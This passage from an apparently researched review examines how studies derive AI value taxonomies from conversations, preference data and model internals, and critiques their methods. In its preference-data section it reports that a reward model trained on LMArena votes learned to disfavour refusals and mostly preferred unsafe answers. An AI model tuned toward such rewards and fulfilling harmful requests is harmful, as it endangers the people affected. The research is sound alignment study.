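Most of what the list records is not moral in the sense of Moral Foundations Theory (MFT). The practical and epistemic groups make up over half of all mentions, and the five most common values are helpfulness, professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness. Few people would call every careless answer morally wrong, even though a thorough one is better. The protective group comes closest to morality, but it also includes technical security, while "moral identity" is in the personal group. Counting the moral values would therefore mean classifying all 3,307 individually, and many cases, such as "intellectual honesty", would be open to dispute.

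Huang and colleagues found that the list had an equivalent for every value on Schwartz's list and on an earlier one by the psychologist Milton Rokeach, as well as analytical values, such as "logical coherence", that few lists of human values include. Honesty, which Landy and Bartels considered the most likely omission from their own materials, is also well represented. But Anthropic had trained Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, so finding honesty in Claude's answers is evidence that the training had some effect, not the discovery of a consideration that nobody had listed.

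### How far to trust the labels

Six reviewers checked the extraction on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They judged the lists of the assistant's values acceptable in 98.8% of cases. The reviewers saw the model's list and had to say whether it covered what they would have written themselves, which is an easier test to pass than a comparison with lists they had written separately. Huang and colleagues also did not measure agreement between the reviewers, which they name as a limitation.

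The reviewers had trouble separating the assistant's values from those in the text it produced. If a user asks for a prayer and Claude writes one, the model may list "religious devotion" as a value. That value shaped the prayer, but it would be odd to call Claude devout.

Anthropic's role makes the results harder to check. It built the assistant, ran the study, and labeled the conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model used in about 91% of them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be inclined to see helpfulness because its training stressed it. To protect users' privacy, no person read the conversations in the main sample, so nobody can relabel them by hand. Anthropic did publish the list of values and the frequency of each. The models studied are also old, since Anthropic has released several generations of successors.

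The privacy measures also removed anything that appeared in only one or a few conversations, so a moral concern that came up twice in 308,210 conversations would have been lost before the clustering began.

### A hierarchy from everyday dilemmas

Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, applied much the same algorithm to choices people faced in their own lives. They used 5,728 posts from four advice forums on Reddit, more than half from a forum where women give advice. An existing data set summarised each post as a dilemma with two options and the drawbacks and benefits of each. The language model GPT-4o then labelled each option with the core value behind it. In one dilemma, it labelled moving to a city "fulfillment" and staying in a small town "stability".

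This gave 2,288 values. Chen and colleagues arranged them in a hierarchy with levels of 175, 33 and 4 groups, and called the top four Exploration & Growth, Security & Stability, Achievement & Impact, and Benevolence & Connection. They also had three language models choose between the options in every dilemma. All three favoured growth over benevolence, whichever forum the dilemmas came from.

Chen and colleagues made several checks:

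- Two of the researchers reviewed 800 of the values GPT-4o had named, and both accepted 92% of them.
- The researchers reversed the order of the options, and 92.5% of the models' choices stayed the same.
- Two researchers sorted 458 of the fine-grained values into the top four groups by hand. They agreed on 423, and the algorithm had made the same assignment for 96.7% of those.

The sorting result is strong, because the algorithm would still match the two researchers on about 89% of the values even if every disagreement between them counted as a failure. But the researchers had to put each value into one of the four groups, so this check could hardly have revealed a missing fifth group. Reversing the options tests the models' choices, not the hierarchy. Chen and colleagues' checks also don't show whether another run, or another model reading the posts, would produce the same four groups.

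GPT-4o had to name one dominant value for each option, which simplifies many dilemmas. If the person in the small town also had a sick father there, staying would serve both stability and care, but the method would record only one.

The four groups correspond quite closely to the four broader types into which Schwartz arranges his values: growth to openness to change, security to conservation, achievement to self-enhancement, and benevolence to self-transcendence. Everyday dilemmas may really have this structure, in which case Schwartz's questionnaires and the Reddit posts support each other. But GPT-4o's training data presumably included a good deal about Schwartz, and models that name clusters may be more likely to use categories from their training data.

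### Who decides how many groups there are

The number of top groups in these hierarchies is a choice the researchers made before clustering. Huang and colleagues asked for five and Chen and colleagues for four. The algorithm then shrinks the list by the same proportion at each step:

*nₗ* / *nₗ*₋₁ = (*n*_top / *n*_base)^(1/(*L* − 1)),

where *nₗ* is the number of groups at level *l*, *n*_base the number of original values, *n*_top the number of groups at the top and *L* the number of levels. With 2,288 values, four top groups and four levels, each level should have about 12% as many entries as the one below it.

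| | Original values | Next level | Next level | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Values in the Wild*, by the formula | 3,307 | 380 | 44 | 5 |
| *Values in the Wild*, final hierarchy | 3,307 | 266 | 26 | 5 |
| *Growth First, Care Second?*, by the formula | 2,288 | 276 | 33 | 4 |
| *Growth First, Care Second?*, final hierarchy | 2,288 | 175 | 33 | 4 |

The final numbers are sometimes lower than the formula gives, probably because both teams removed near-duplicates. Otherwise, the settings determine the shape of the hierarchy. Someone who asked for seven top groups would get about seven, so these studies are not evidence that there are four or five basic kinds of value.

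### Grouping values by what goes together

The psycho-lexical approach assumes that people invent words for the differences that matter to them, so a dictionary contains most of the words a psychologist needs. Researchers collect these words, ask many people how well each one applies to them, and run a factor analysis on the answers. This groups words by how people's answers correlate, so words with different meanings can belong together. The approach became known through research on personality, and psychologists later applied it to words for values.

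Ye and colleagues (2025) adapted the psycho-lexical approach for language models in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*. They collected value words from text written by models, measured how strongly different models expressed each value, and found five factors in the measurements: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. They report that this system fits the data better than Schwartz's values, better predicts how safe a model is, and works better as a target for alignment. As with Axies, the new list had an advantage, because Ye and colleagues derived it from the kind of text on which they tested it, while Schwartz designed his for people.

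Anthropic has since done something similar with its own list. For Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026), researchers first merged the 3,307 values by hand into 339 with distinct meanings. A model then marked each of the 339 as present or absent in 309,815 conversations in 20 languages, and the researchers looked for axes that summarise which values occur together. They found four:

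- deference versus caution
- warmth versus rigor
- depth versus brevity
- candor versus execution (being open about uncertainty versus giving a polished, confident answer)

None of these matches one of the five groups in *Values in the Wild*. For example, values about the quality of an answer are spread across several axes and fall at opposite ends. Transparency contributes to rigor and candor, while optimisation contributes to execution. Grouping the same list by co-occurrence therefore gives quite different results from grouping it by meaning.

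The four axes capture only 15% of the variation, and The Decoder points out that this is the variation left after the researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the user's own values. If all 339 values varied independently and equally, any four would capture 4/339, or about 1.2%. The axes therefore reflect a real tendency for some values to occur together. The other 85% could come from labelling errors, or from many smaller patterns that four axes can't express. We can't tell from the figures how much comes from each, so we can't infer the number of dimensions from the 15%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under study, assigned the labels.

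### Does a list from conversations predict behaviour better?

There is more reason to think a list of values describes something real if it predicts behaviour that was not used to make it. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, studied how training a model on one value changes its behaviour on others. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. They trained separate copies of four open models on 49 of these values, one value per copy, using two training methods, and tested each copy on all 66.

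Their measure is the share of the remaining gap to 100% that training closes. For example, if a model acts on honesty in 60% of cases before training on some other value and in 80% after, the training has closed half of the 40-point gap, so the score is 0.5. The score is negative if the model gets worse.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether similar values affect each other more. When they measured similarity by embedding the values' descriptions, as *Values in the Wild* does, the rank correlation between similarity and the training effects was only 0.05. Measures based on the models' internal activity reached 0.45. The highest correlation possible for a measure of this kind was about 0.89.

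Next they built a new grouping from the 266 finer groups in *Values in the Wild*, using internal activity to decide which belonged together, and sorted the constitution's values into it. They scored this grouping and two existing ones on how well each brought together values with similar training effects, measured in standard deviations above random groupings of the same sizes. The new grouping scored 2.61. LitmusValues, a set of 16 categories based on theories of human values, scored 1.62, and the original grouping from *Values in the Wild* scored 0.95.

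In Liu and colleagues' test of which values models learn together, the usual procedure of grouping phrases by meaning did only slightly better than chance, and worse than categories that researchers had set in advance. Groups that fail this test might still describe how people judge. The comparison does not show that the list from conversations predicts behaviour better than the list from the constitution, because Liu and colleagues trained and tested models only on values from the constitution. They used the values from conversations to build a grouping.

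### New dimensions or finer names

A list of thousands of values may cover little more than Schwartz's ten. Anthropic's researchers merged 3,307 phrases into 339, so about nine in ten were near-synonyms of another phrase or versions of a broader value. The remaining 339 might still be more specific names for a few familiar values.

When crowd workers labelled the energy opinions with both Schwartz's values and the Axies values, Schwartz's self-direction and universalism each matched several Axies values. Schwartz's universalism includes protecting nature, so "landscape preservation" is largely a more precise name for part of it. Liscio and colleagues conclude that when a Schwartz value clearly corresponds to values in their lists, it often corresponds to several more detailed ones. However, the overlap was weak overall, and some entries, such as "distrust", do not clearly fit any of Schwartz's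 ten values.

*Values in the Wild* includes "patient autonomy", which comes close to consent, along with "team autonomy" and "learner autonomy". Huang and colleagues treat all three as versions of autonomy in different settings. Suppose a system has only a single, general score for autonomy. It might give 8 out of 10 for a violation of autonomy both to an operation on an unwilling patient and to a timetable forced on an unwilling student, with equal scores on everything else. If people judge the two cases alike, "patient autonomy" is only a more specific name for autonomy. If they consistently judge the operation more harshly, the general score leaves out something that matters to them. Researchers would then have to check whether a combination of existing categories explains the difference, for instance because violations of autonomy count for more when they involve a person's body.

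The same goes for "filial piety", another of Claude's rarer values. Curry and colleagues had predicted it as a combination of family values and deference, and finding the phrase in a conversation can't show whether it is more than that combination.

Prediction is thus a better test than the number of phrases, and there is some evidence that values learned from text can predict behaviour. Liscio and colleagues cite earlier work by Boyd and colleagues, who found that values learned from free writing, such as Facebook posts, predicted everyday behaviour better than answers to Schwartz's questionnaire did. This suggests that the posts contained something the questionnaire missed, which may have been a value or just more detail about what people do all day.

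More specific names for values can be useful even if they add no dimension. Two values in the same broad category can conflict, and a system that scores only the category will miss the conflict. Anthropic used the 3,307 values to write scenarios that force a model to favour one value over another, including trade-offs that the written specifications for models don't cover. It tested twelve models and found many cases where they behaved differently. A list of only "helpful, honest and harmless" could not have produced most of these scenarios, because many of the conflicts are between two ways of being helpful or two ways of being honest.

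### What people leave unsaid

People rarely state a consideration that nobody disputes. A citizen writing about energy policy won't add that the government shouldn't torture its opponents, so a list of values derived from such writing won't include that conviction. Deriving values from text therefore tends to miss the ones everyone shares, as factor analysis does.

In Claude's conversations, Huang and colleagues found that Claude stated its values openly more often when it resisted or redirected a request, and that these were mainly ethical and epistemic values. In cooperative conversations, its values stayed implicit. Strong resistance occurred in only 3% of conversations. Counting only explicit statements would therefore mostly capture the values that Claude expresses when a request challenges them.

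Researchers can also ask the reader to infer what a writer leaves implicit, but then some of the values may come from the reader. *Values in the Wild* had a model record only the values that users stated, but let it also infer the assistant's values from what the assistant did. The model found no user values in 54.9% of conversations and no assistant values in only 1.4%. Some of this gap is real, since people often just ask for help. The rest depends on how much the model inferred, and a model asked to name a value will usually name one, even when the text is only the title of a listing for plastic desserts.

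Inference also depends on the consideration having a name. The extraction prompts ask for one to four words, which is enough for "patient autonomy" but not for a wrong that has no name. If a writer describes such a wrong at length, the model will probably label it with the closest familiar phrase, and the clustering will group that phrase with similar ones. The description would still be in the text, but not in the list that the researchers analyse.

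Frequency is also a poor guide to importance. Helpfulness appears in 23.4% of Claude's conversations and many values in fewer than 0.04%, but a rare consideration can decide the cases where it arises. Consent may come up in few of a hospital's records because most patients agree to their treatment, but when a patient refuses, it may matter more than any other consideration.

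## Preference data: what the judgments used in training actually reward

Developers train assistants partly on preference data. Each record contains a prompt, two answers, and a rater's choice between them. Developers often use these records to train a reward model, which predicts the rater's choice, and then train the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters usually give no reasons, so their choices may reflect values missing from every taxonomy, along with anything else that makes an answer more appealing.

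### Finding features in the difference between two answers

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, look for what raters respond to without starting from a list of guesses. Their method has four steps:

1. A neural network turns each answer into an embedding, and the researchers subtract one embedding from the other.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a network that re-describes its input as a few active features out of a larger stock, learns 32 features from these differences. About four are active for any one pair, and the sign of a feature shows which answer has more of it.
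3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words. A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if the second model's labels correlate with its values.
4. A logistic regression estimates how the feature affects the choice:

P(A preferred) = σ(*α* + *βz* + *γℓ*).

Here *z* is the value of the feature, *ℓ* is the difference in length between the answers, and σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^−*t*) turns any number into a probability. Raters often prefer longer answers, so without *ℓ* a feature would look attractive just because it is common in long answers.

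On five datasets, the features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, where chance is 0.5. A reward model that read the full text reached 0.766. On average, the features recovered 67% of the reward model's advantage over chance, ranging from 93% on votes from the website LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF, a collection of judgments about helpful and harmless answers. They also recovered 84% of the advantage of a regression on the full embeddings. The part the features don't explain could include a missing moral consideration, but it could also include anything that depends on the prompt, such as whether the answer is correct.

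As with clusters, researchers choose the number of features. When Movva and colleagues allowed 128 features on one dataset, they got 72 distinct, describable ones instead of 24. Across the datasets, the extra features did not improve predictions. The descriptions also fit the features only loosely. Over all 32 features, the correlation between a feature and the labels based on its description averaged only 0.33.

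### What the answers let raters express

Only the last step uses the raters' choices. The first three show how the answers differ. Movva and colleagues call these differences the dataset's measurable preferences, and they call the features that predict choices its expressed preferences. If both answers in every pair tell the doctor to respect a patient's refusal, the choices can't show whether raters care about consent.

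Two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, show how much preference judgments depend on how the answers were generated. Both gave raters the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 different models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the topic at all. For Community Alignment, a single model was told to write four answers to each prompt that expressed diverse values. Those answers differ in content, for example in whether they bring up social justice or tradition.

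The table covers all seven datasets, from which the researchers removed prompts with objectively correct answers. It shows how many features had a reliable description, how many of those predicted choices, and which feature had the largest effect. The effect is the change, in percentage points, in an answer's chance of being chosen when it has more rather than less of the feature, at equal length.

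| Dataset | Described | Predictive | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 22 | 7 | refuses the request (−31) |
| Community Alignment | 31 | 29 | prose instead of lists (−48) |
| HH-RLHF | 24 | 15 | four features tied, including engaging with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| PRISM | 23 | 13 | informative answer of several sentences (+44) |
| Reddit comments | 25 | 12 | concise, direct advice (+31) |
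| PKU-SafeRLHF | 16 | 7 | fulfils a harmful request (−34) |
| Tulu 3 | 19 | 15 | coherent, fluent language (+43) |

### Style, safety and a few moral features

Most of the largest effects concern the quality or form of the writing. LMArena users favour headings, lists and bold type (+19), and Reddit users favour informal language (+7).

Raters for HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF mark down answers that help with wrongdoing, while LMArena users vote against refusals, often in favour of sexual or otherwise toxic content. A reward model trained on the LMArena votes picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of safety tests, where guessing would give 25%. After Movva and colleagues reversed the 1,000 votes in which the refusal feature was strongest, a model trained on the altered votes scored 46.2%, with no clear loss on other tests. The original votes don't show that users consider toxic content morally acceptable,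 because users wrote the prompts themselves and had an obvious reason to vote against a refusal.

Few features look moral. In PRISM, raters favour neutral discussion of religion (+9) and mark down both definitive opinions (−8) and a refusal to express any opinion on controversial topics (−14). These preferences may reflect fairness towards other views or just good manners. In Community Alignment, raters favour traditional, cautious choices that respect authority (+17) and mark down answers that stress sustainability (−34). None of these is clearly missing from existing taxonomies. Moral Foundations Theory (MFT) includes authority, and Schwartz's universalism covers protecting nature.

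### Asking a language model for the principles

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that relies on a language model's guesses about why raters chose as they did. Constitutional AI is a training method in which a model judges answers by a written list of principles, called a constitution. The inverse method starts from the raters' judgments and searches for the list.

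For each pair, a language model takes the two answers and the winner and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as preferring the more polite answer. Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs and records whether it favours the winner, favours the loser or doesn't apply. Each principle's score is the number of times it favours the winner minus the number of times it favours the loser, and the highest-scoring principles form the constitution. The final test is whether a model can reproduce the raters' choices using only the constitution.

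This test gives little information when the model's choices already match the raters'. On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary human judgments, a model agreed with the raters about equally often with and without a constitution. Findeis and colleagues therefore also reversed all the choices, so that the answer the raters had rejected counted as preferred. Agreement with the reversed choices rose from 27% without a constitution to 66% with one, so the constitution carried information. The problem remains for moral considerations that models have already learned. If a model already rates operating on an unwilling patient as wrong, it would reproduce the raters' choices without a principle about consent, so the test couldn't show that the principle was needed.

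A principle about consent might not reach the final test, because by default the method discards principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. Findeis and colleagues also acknowledge that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well, much as different rotations do in factor analysis.

Length and formatting were correlated with the raters' choices here too. A principle favouring "overly lengthy" answers applied to 97% of LMArena pairs and matched the choice in 57% of those. One favouring numbered lists matched 73% of the AlpacaEval choices to which it applied. The method finds correlations rather than reasons, so the raters may not have consciously followed either principle.

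Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking each method's top ten features per dataset. Of the sparse autoencoder's 50 features, 43 significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the earlier method's 50 principles. The earlier method also missed LMArena users' preference for unsafe answers. But it did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, where eight of its principles and only four of the autoencoder's features remained significant in a joint regression. Using both methods makes sense because the earlier one tends to find broad principles, while the sparse autoencoder finds narrower patterns.

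### Readable features and accurate features

Developers increasingly use language models as raters because human judgments are expensive. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, had three models judge 27,734 pairs of answers from Community Alignment, LMArena and PRISM. They compared several ways of extracting 32 features. A feature counted as interpretable if a model given its description could identify which answer in new pairs had more of it, significantly more often than chance.

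| Method | Interpretable features | AUC for the three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 4 | 0.63–0.67 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 18 | 0.61–0.66 |
| Larger sparse autoencoder, keeping the 32 most predictive features | 7–17 | 0.63–0.67 |
| Network trained on the choices, then principal components | 0–4 | 0.81–0.84 |
| Network trained on the choices, then sparse autoencoder | 4–6 | 0.81–0.84 |

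Principal components and the sparse autoencoder predict about equally well, but the sparse autoencoder yields over four times as many interpretable features. Movva and colleagues found nearly the same ratio with human raters, an average of 19.6 interpretable features for the sparse autoencoder and 4.9 for principal components. They also got similar features from a second run with a different random seed, though sparse autoencoders aren't always this stable.

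The networks trained on the choices predict far better, but hardly any of their features have a usable description. Wedgwood and colleagues take this as a sign that judgments depend on the answers in a nonlinear way. However, the networks also received the prompt, which the simpler methods did not, and part of their advantage may come from that. The prompt matters for moral considerations because they are often relevant to one question but not to another.

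The three judges agreed with each other about 82% of the time and with humans about 70% of the time. All three favoured answers that stress concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes over flexibility and uncertainty, while humans tended to prefer the opposite. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also about six points less favourable than humans to answers that fulfil harmful requests.

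In a further comparison, on Reddit questions about law and academic life, GPT-5.1 agreed with users in only about 30% of pairs, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Wedgwood and colleagues attribute this to taste, such as users preferring short, informal comments. But if the labels had been swapped by mistake, the true agreement would be about 70%, the same as on the other data. The labels should be checked before the reported differences are treated as discoveries about human values.

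### When a predictive feature is only formatting

Whether an answer uses prose instead of lists affects choices in Community Alignment more than any other feature, including every feature that concerns values. The effect is −48 points, which means that, at equal length, the answer in prose wins only about 26% of the time.

Looking for features that divide people does not help either. In Community Alignment, raters disagree more about prose versus lists than about any other feature. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters prefer prose, and the preference varies with age, education and gender. A feature can therefore predict choices, divide raters and appeal differently to different social groups even when it concerns only formatting.

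A feature's moral name can also suggest the wrong reason for raters' choices. Movva and colleagues conclude that raters penalised sustainability mainly because it had nothing to do with the question. In one pair, a user asks for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommends renting or buying second-hand. This explanation is plausible, since three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centre or left and so seem unlikely to be indifferent to the environment. However, the size of the penalty varies with raters' politics, so their values probably play some part.

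The penalty for answers about sustainability may have another cause, because the regression tests one feature at a time and controls only for length. Answers that give concrete suggestions and don't turn the question into an ethical or social critique gain 36 points. If the answers about sustainability were also less direct, some of their penalty would be for not answering the question. The directness feature has the same problem, since its description combines being practical with leaving ethics out.

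Before calling a feature like sustainability moral, researchers would have to compare pairs of answers that differ only in that feature, as with consent in the hospital example, and match in length, directness and formatting. They would also have to vary the question. Concern for the environment should matter more when a user asks whether to fly or take the train than when they ask what to wear.

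Raters' judgments also depend on the question they are asked. Asking which answer is better encourages them to weigh usefulness, taste and morality together. If a second group judged which answer is more ethical, a preference for lists should mostly disappear, while the effect of a moral feature should persist or grow.

People asked for an ethical judgment may still judge on other grounds. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model give reasons for each option in everyday dilemmas and condensed the reasons into ten dimensions. They then asked people which action was "more ethical or understandable". The dimensions predicted held-out choices 8.1 percentage points better than ten random directions. The ten dimensions include moral integrity and privacy, but also efficiency, creativity and decisiveness. People may count efficiency as a moral reason,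 or they may have chosen the action they found more understandable.

Researchers could ask the raters whether a feature was among their reasons. Wojtowicz and colleagues let some participants confirm or remove what the model had inferred about their preferences. This improved predictions for moral dilemmas by 4.5 points. In a parallel study on choosing films, it did not improve predictions, yet participants preferred the profile that used their feedback. People can therefore endorse a description that doesn't help predict their choices, so their agreement can't replace the experiments.

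Asking people who have nothing to gain from the answer would also help. Graham and colleagues' first criterion for a moral foundation was that people apply it to conduct that doesn't affect them. Someone who likes lists doesn't usually think other people do wrong by writing in paragraphs. For the LMArena refusals, researchers could show the same pairs to people who hadn't written the prompts and ask whether the assistant should have complied.

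## Model internals: whether language models organise morality as the taxonomies do

Researchers who have a language model's weights can study its values through the numbers it computes while producing an answer, as well as through the answer itself. They can check whether these numbers distinguish care from fairness, or contain moral distinctions that no taxonomy names.

In an early study, *BERT has a Moral Compass*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2019) turned questions such as "Should I kill people?" into sentence embeddings and looked for the direction along which they varied most. With the network Sentence-BERT, one direction accounted for far more of the variation than any other, and it ran from things one shouldn't do to things one should. With another network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, they found several directions and no clear moral one. The choice of actions probably matters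 as much as the network. The verbs in the questions came from a previous study, which had picked those most strongly associated with lists of positive and negative words, so they differed mainly in how good or bad they sound. Some of the positive ones are about celebrating or travelling, which are not moral duties. Embeddings of these two groups will tend to vary most along the line between them, even if the network can express other moral distinctions.

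### A direction for each foundation

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) looked for a separate direction for each of the five original foundations in seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model came in a base version, trained only to predict text, and an instruct version, trained further to follow instructions, for a total of 14.

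A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, the model's activity at that layer. Yu and colleagues gave the models about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each foundation and about 200 in which someone merely breaks a social convention. A language model had written most of them, and human experts checked them. The care direction at a given layer is then

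*v* = (average activity for care scenarios) − (average activity for convention scenarios),

rescaled to length 1. The other four directions work the same way.

The researchers tested the directions on text they had not used to compute them, the Reddit comments that Trager and colleagues' annotators had labelled. If the care direction captures something real, comments labelled "care" should lie further along it than non-moral comments do. They measured the gap as the difference between the two groups' mean scores, divided by the standard deviation within the groups.

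The gap was significant for all five foundations in all seven base models, but it was usually small, ranging from 0.16 to 0.71. The median was 0.39 for authority and 0.24 for loyalty, and the corresponding median AUCs were 0.61 and 0.56, where chance is 0.5. These figures are somewhat too high because the researchers used each model's best layer, chose it using the same comments on which they measured the gap, and considered only layers where the gap had the right sign. In the base version of the smaller Llama model, the gap had the wrong sign in a third of the layers. Yu and colleagues describe the directions as "highly separable", which overstates these results.

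Base models already have these directions, so they must come from learning to predict text and not from later training in good behaviour. Later training changed the directions in ways that depended on the developer. It widened the care gap by 0.35 in the smaller Llama model but narrowed the gaps for all five foundations in the smallest Qwen model.

### Three groups where the theory has two

Separating each foundation from non-moral text doesn't show that the foundations differ from each other. Yu and colleagues therefore also measured the gap between every pair of foundations. Moral Foundations Theory (MFT) groups care with fairness, and loyalty with authority and sanctity. The models didn't reproduce this grouping:

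| | What MFT's grouping predicts | What the 14 models showed |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | close to care | closer to authority than to care in 12 |
| Sanctity | close to loyalty and authority | far from the other four in 12 |
| Loyalty and authority | close to each other | only 0.06 to 0.27 apart in all 14 |

In the instruct version of the smaller Llama model, sanctity and authority were 0.82 apart, while loyalty and authority were only 0.07 apart. The result is closer to three groups (care, sanctity, and a cluster of fairness, loyalty and authority) than to five distinct foundations. This weakens the paper's conclusion that the models separate morality into several irreducible dimensions, which Yu and colleagues offer as support for value pluralism.

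They suggest that training which rewards compliance pulled fairness, loyalty and authority together. The cluster is tightest in three of the instruct models, but loyalty and authority are also close in all seven base models, so instruction tuning can't be the whole explanation. The Reddit labels may also be partly responsible. If annotators had trouble telling loyalty from authority in short comments, the comments labelled with each would overlap however well a model distinguished the concepts. The isolation of sanctity is more interesting, because people in Landy and Bartels's experiments also set purity apart from authority and loyalty. The rarity of purity violations accounted for much of that separation, however.

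### What happens when researchers alter a direction

To find out whether the directions affect answers, Yu and colleagues changed them while the models filled in the second MFT questionnaire. This technique, called steering, adds a multiple of a direction to the activity at one layer:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*.

Here *h* is the original activity and *α* is the strength of the change. A positive *α* along the care direction should raise the model's care score, and a negative one should lower it. The seven strengths tested, including zero, went up to 20% of the typical size of the activity. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score rose almost in a straight line with *α* (an R² of at least 0.90). Changing the activity did little damage to the models' other abilities. In the 11 models tested for this, scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.25 percentage points.

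The effects varied in size. In the instruct version of the smaller Llama model, each unit of *α* raised the care score by 0.239 but the authority score by only 0.041. The figure of 68 out of 70 is based on the layer with the steepest slope, chosen separately for each foundation, so it means only that steering works in at least one layer.

These results are good evidence that the directions influence answers, but weaker evidence that each direction influences a separate value. The slopes cover only the foundation that matches each direction, so a direction that made a model agree more strongly with every moral statement would give the same kind of result.

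Another experiment comes closer to testing this. The researchers steered 14 models from authority towards care and gave them a questionnaire for the Schwartz values. In theory, universalism and benevolence should rise, and tradition and conformity should fall. Of 84 changes (six scores for each model), 64 went in the predicted direction. That would clearly be better than chance if the changes were independent, but two of the six scores are averages that include the other four. On a question about political views, only 4 of the 14 models moved in the predicted direction.

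### Finer features, selected with the taxonomy

Yu and colleagues then broke the directions down using sparse autoencoders, each with 33,000 to 131,000 features, that other researchers had trained on four of the models. For each foundation at each layer, they took the ten features closest to the foundation's direction. GPT-5.1 read the web texts that activated each feature most strongly and described what they had in common, and five human reviewers checked the features it had assigned to a foundation.

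Some features in the care group respond to physical suffering and others to emotional distress, so a model can distinguish concerns that the taxonomy groups under one foundation. In 17 of 20 cases, steering with the ten features together changed questionnaire answers more than steering with the foundation's direction did.

This procedure could hardly have found a moral concern outside the taxonomy, because the researchers had selected features for their similarity to the five foundations. GPT-5.1 also had to assign each feature to one of the five or to "none", and its instructions counted autonomy as part of fairness. It would therefore probably have labelled a feature that responds to patients refusing treatment as fairness.

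Some of the labels also fit their features only loosely. The authority features include one for job titles containing "assistant", such as assistant professor, and one for polite, expert answers to questions. One fairness feature responds to discussions of the quality of scientific evidence. GPT-5.1 found no clear loyalty features, which Yu and colleagues attribute to having sampled too few web texts.

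### Sorting the activity without labels

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, tested whether a model's activity groups by moral foundation without supplied labels. The study covers three base models from the research institute Ai2, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. A language model wrote 40 pairs of sentences for each of six foundations, including liberty. Each pair has a moral sentence and a neutral one matched for length, structure and topic.

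Reblitz-Richardson first trained a linear probe for each foundation on 32 of the pairs and tested it on the other eight. In the smaller models, every probe reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer. With only 16 test sentences, a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 79%. A bigger problem is that the tests only measured whether each probe could separate moral sentences from neutral ones. A general detector of moral content could have passed all six without being able to distinguish care from fairness, for example.

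The angles between the probes' directions are more informative. The average cosine similarity between the six directions was about 0.26, whereas it would have been close to 1 if all the probes had found the same general detector. Six probes for non-moral contrasts, such as past versus present tense, averaged only 0.013. The moral directions are mostly different but share a component. This component may be moral relevance, but it may also be emotional charge, since moral sentences tend to be more upsetting than neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the study can't tell these apart.

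For the test without labels, Reblitz-Richardson applied two clustering algorithms, one of them k-means, to the largest model's activity on the moral sentences. Adjusted mutual information measures how much a sentence's cluster reveals about its foundation. It is 1 if the clusters match the foundations perfectly and 0 if they match no better than random groups would. The highest value in any layer was 0.032, and in most layers it was about zero. The algorithm could choose any number of clusters from two to eight. Two clusters holding three whole foundations each would score below 1, but still far above 0.032.

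The activity didn't form a rival taxonomy either. The silhouette score, which approaches 1 when clusters are compact and far apart, was only 0.06 to 0.08. Any weak clusters more likely reflect topic or wording. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that they reflect the component that all moral sentences share, but this seems doubtful because every sentence in the test was moral.

### How much weight the failure to find MFT's groups can bear

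Reblitz-Richardson also tested whether the six directions fall into MFT's two broad groups, with care, fairness and liberty in one group and the other three in the second. Grouping the directions by similarity didn't produce this division in any layer of any model.

The accompanying significance test could not have supported MFT whatever the data looked like, because six foundations can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways. Even if MFT's division had fitted best, the *p*-value would have been 0.10, and researchers usually require less than 0.05. The observed values in the smallest model were 0.40 to 0.80, so MFT's division never ranked better than fourth. This doesn't rule out a weak tendency towards the two groups, but Yu and colleagues didn't find them either in larger models from other developers, which makes the negative result more credible.

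The two studies found different groupings in place of MFT's. In Reblitz-Richardson's smallest model, care and sanctity fell into the same cluster in 10 of 16 layers, while in most of Yu and colleagues' models both stood apart. Either the models differ, or the pattern depends on the sentences each study used.

There is some evidence that the directions depend heavily on the sentences used to compute them. Reblitz-Richardson recomputed the directions from 30 vignettes that psychologists had written and validated. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions for each foundation ranged from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty. The similarity between unrelated directions in this model would rarely differ from zero by more than about 0.03, so the resemblance is real. But a "care direction" that changes this much with the sentences is still a rough estimate, partly because each foundation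 had only five vignettes. The study also has a single author and covers only one developer's models, and nobody has yet repeated the clustering on larger ones.

### Why a probe can succeed where clustering fails

It may seem contradictory that a probe can identify care sentences almost perfectly while clustering can't find them at all. An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose a model's activity consists of two numbers, one reflecting the setting of a sentence and the other its foundation:

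| Sentence | Setting | Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Care, in a hospital | 10 | 1 |
| Fairness, in a hospital | 10 | −1 |
| Care, in an office | −10 | 1 |
| Fairness, in an office | −10 | −1 |

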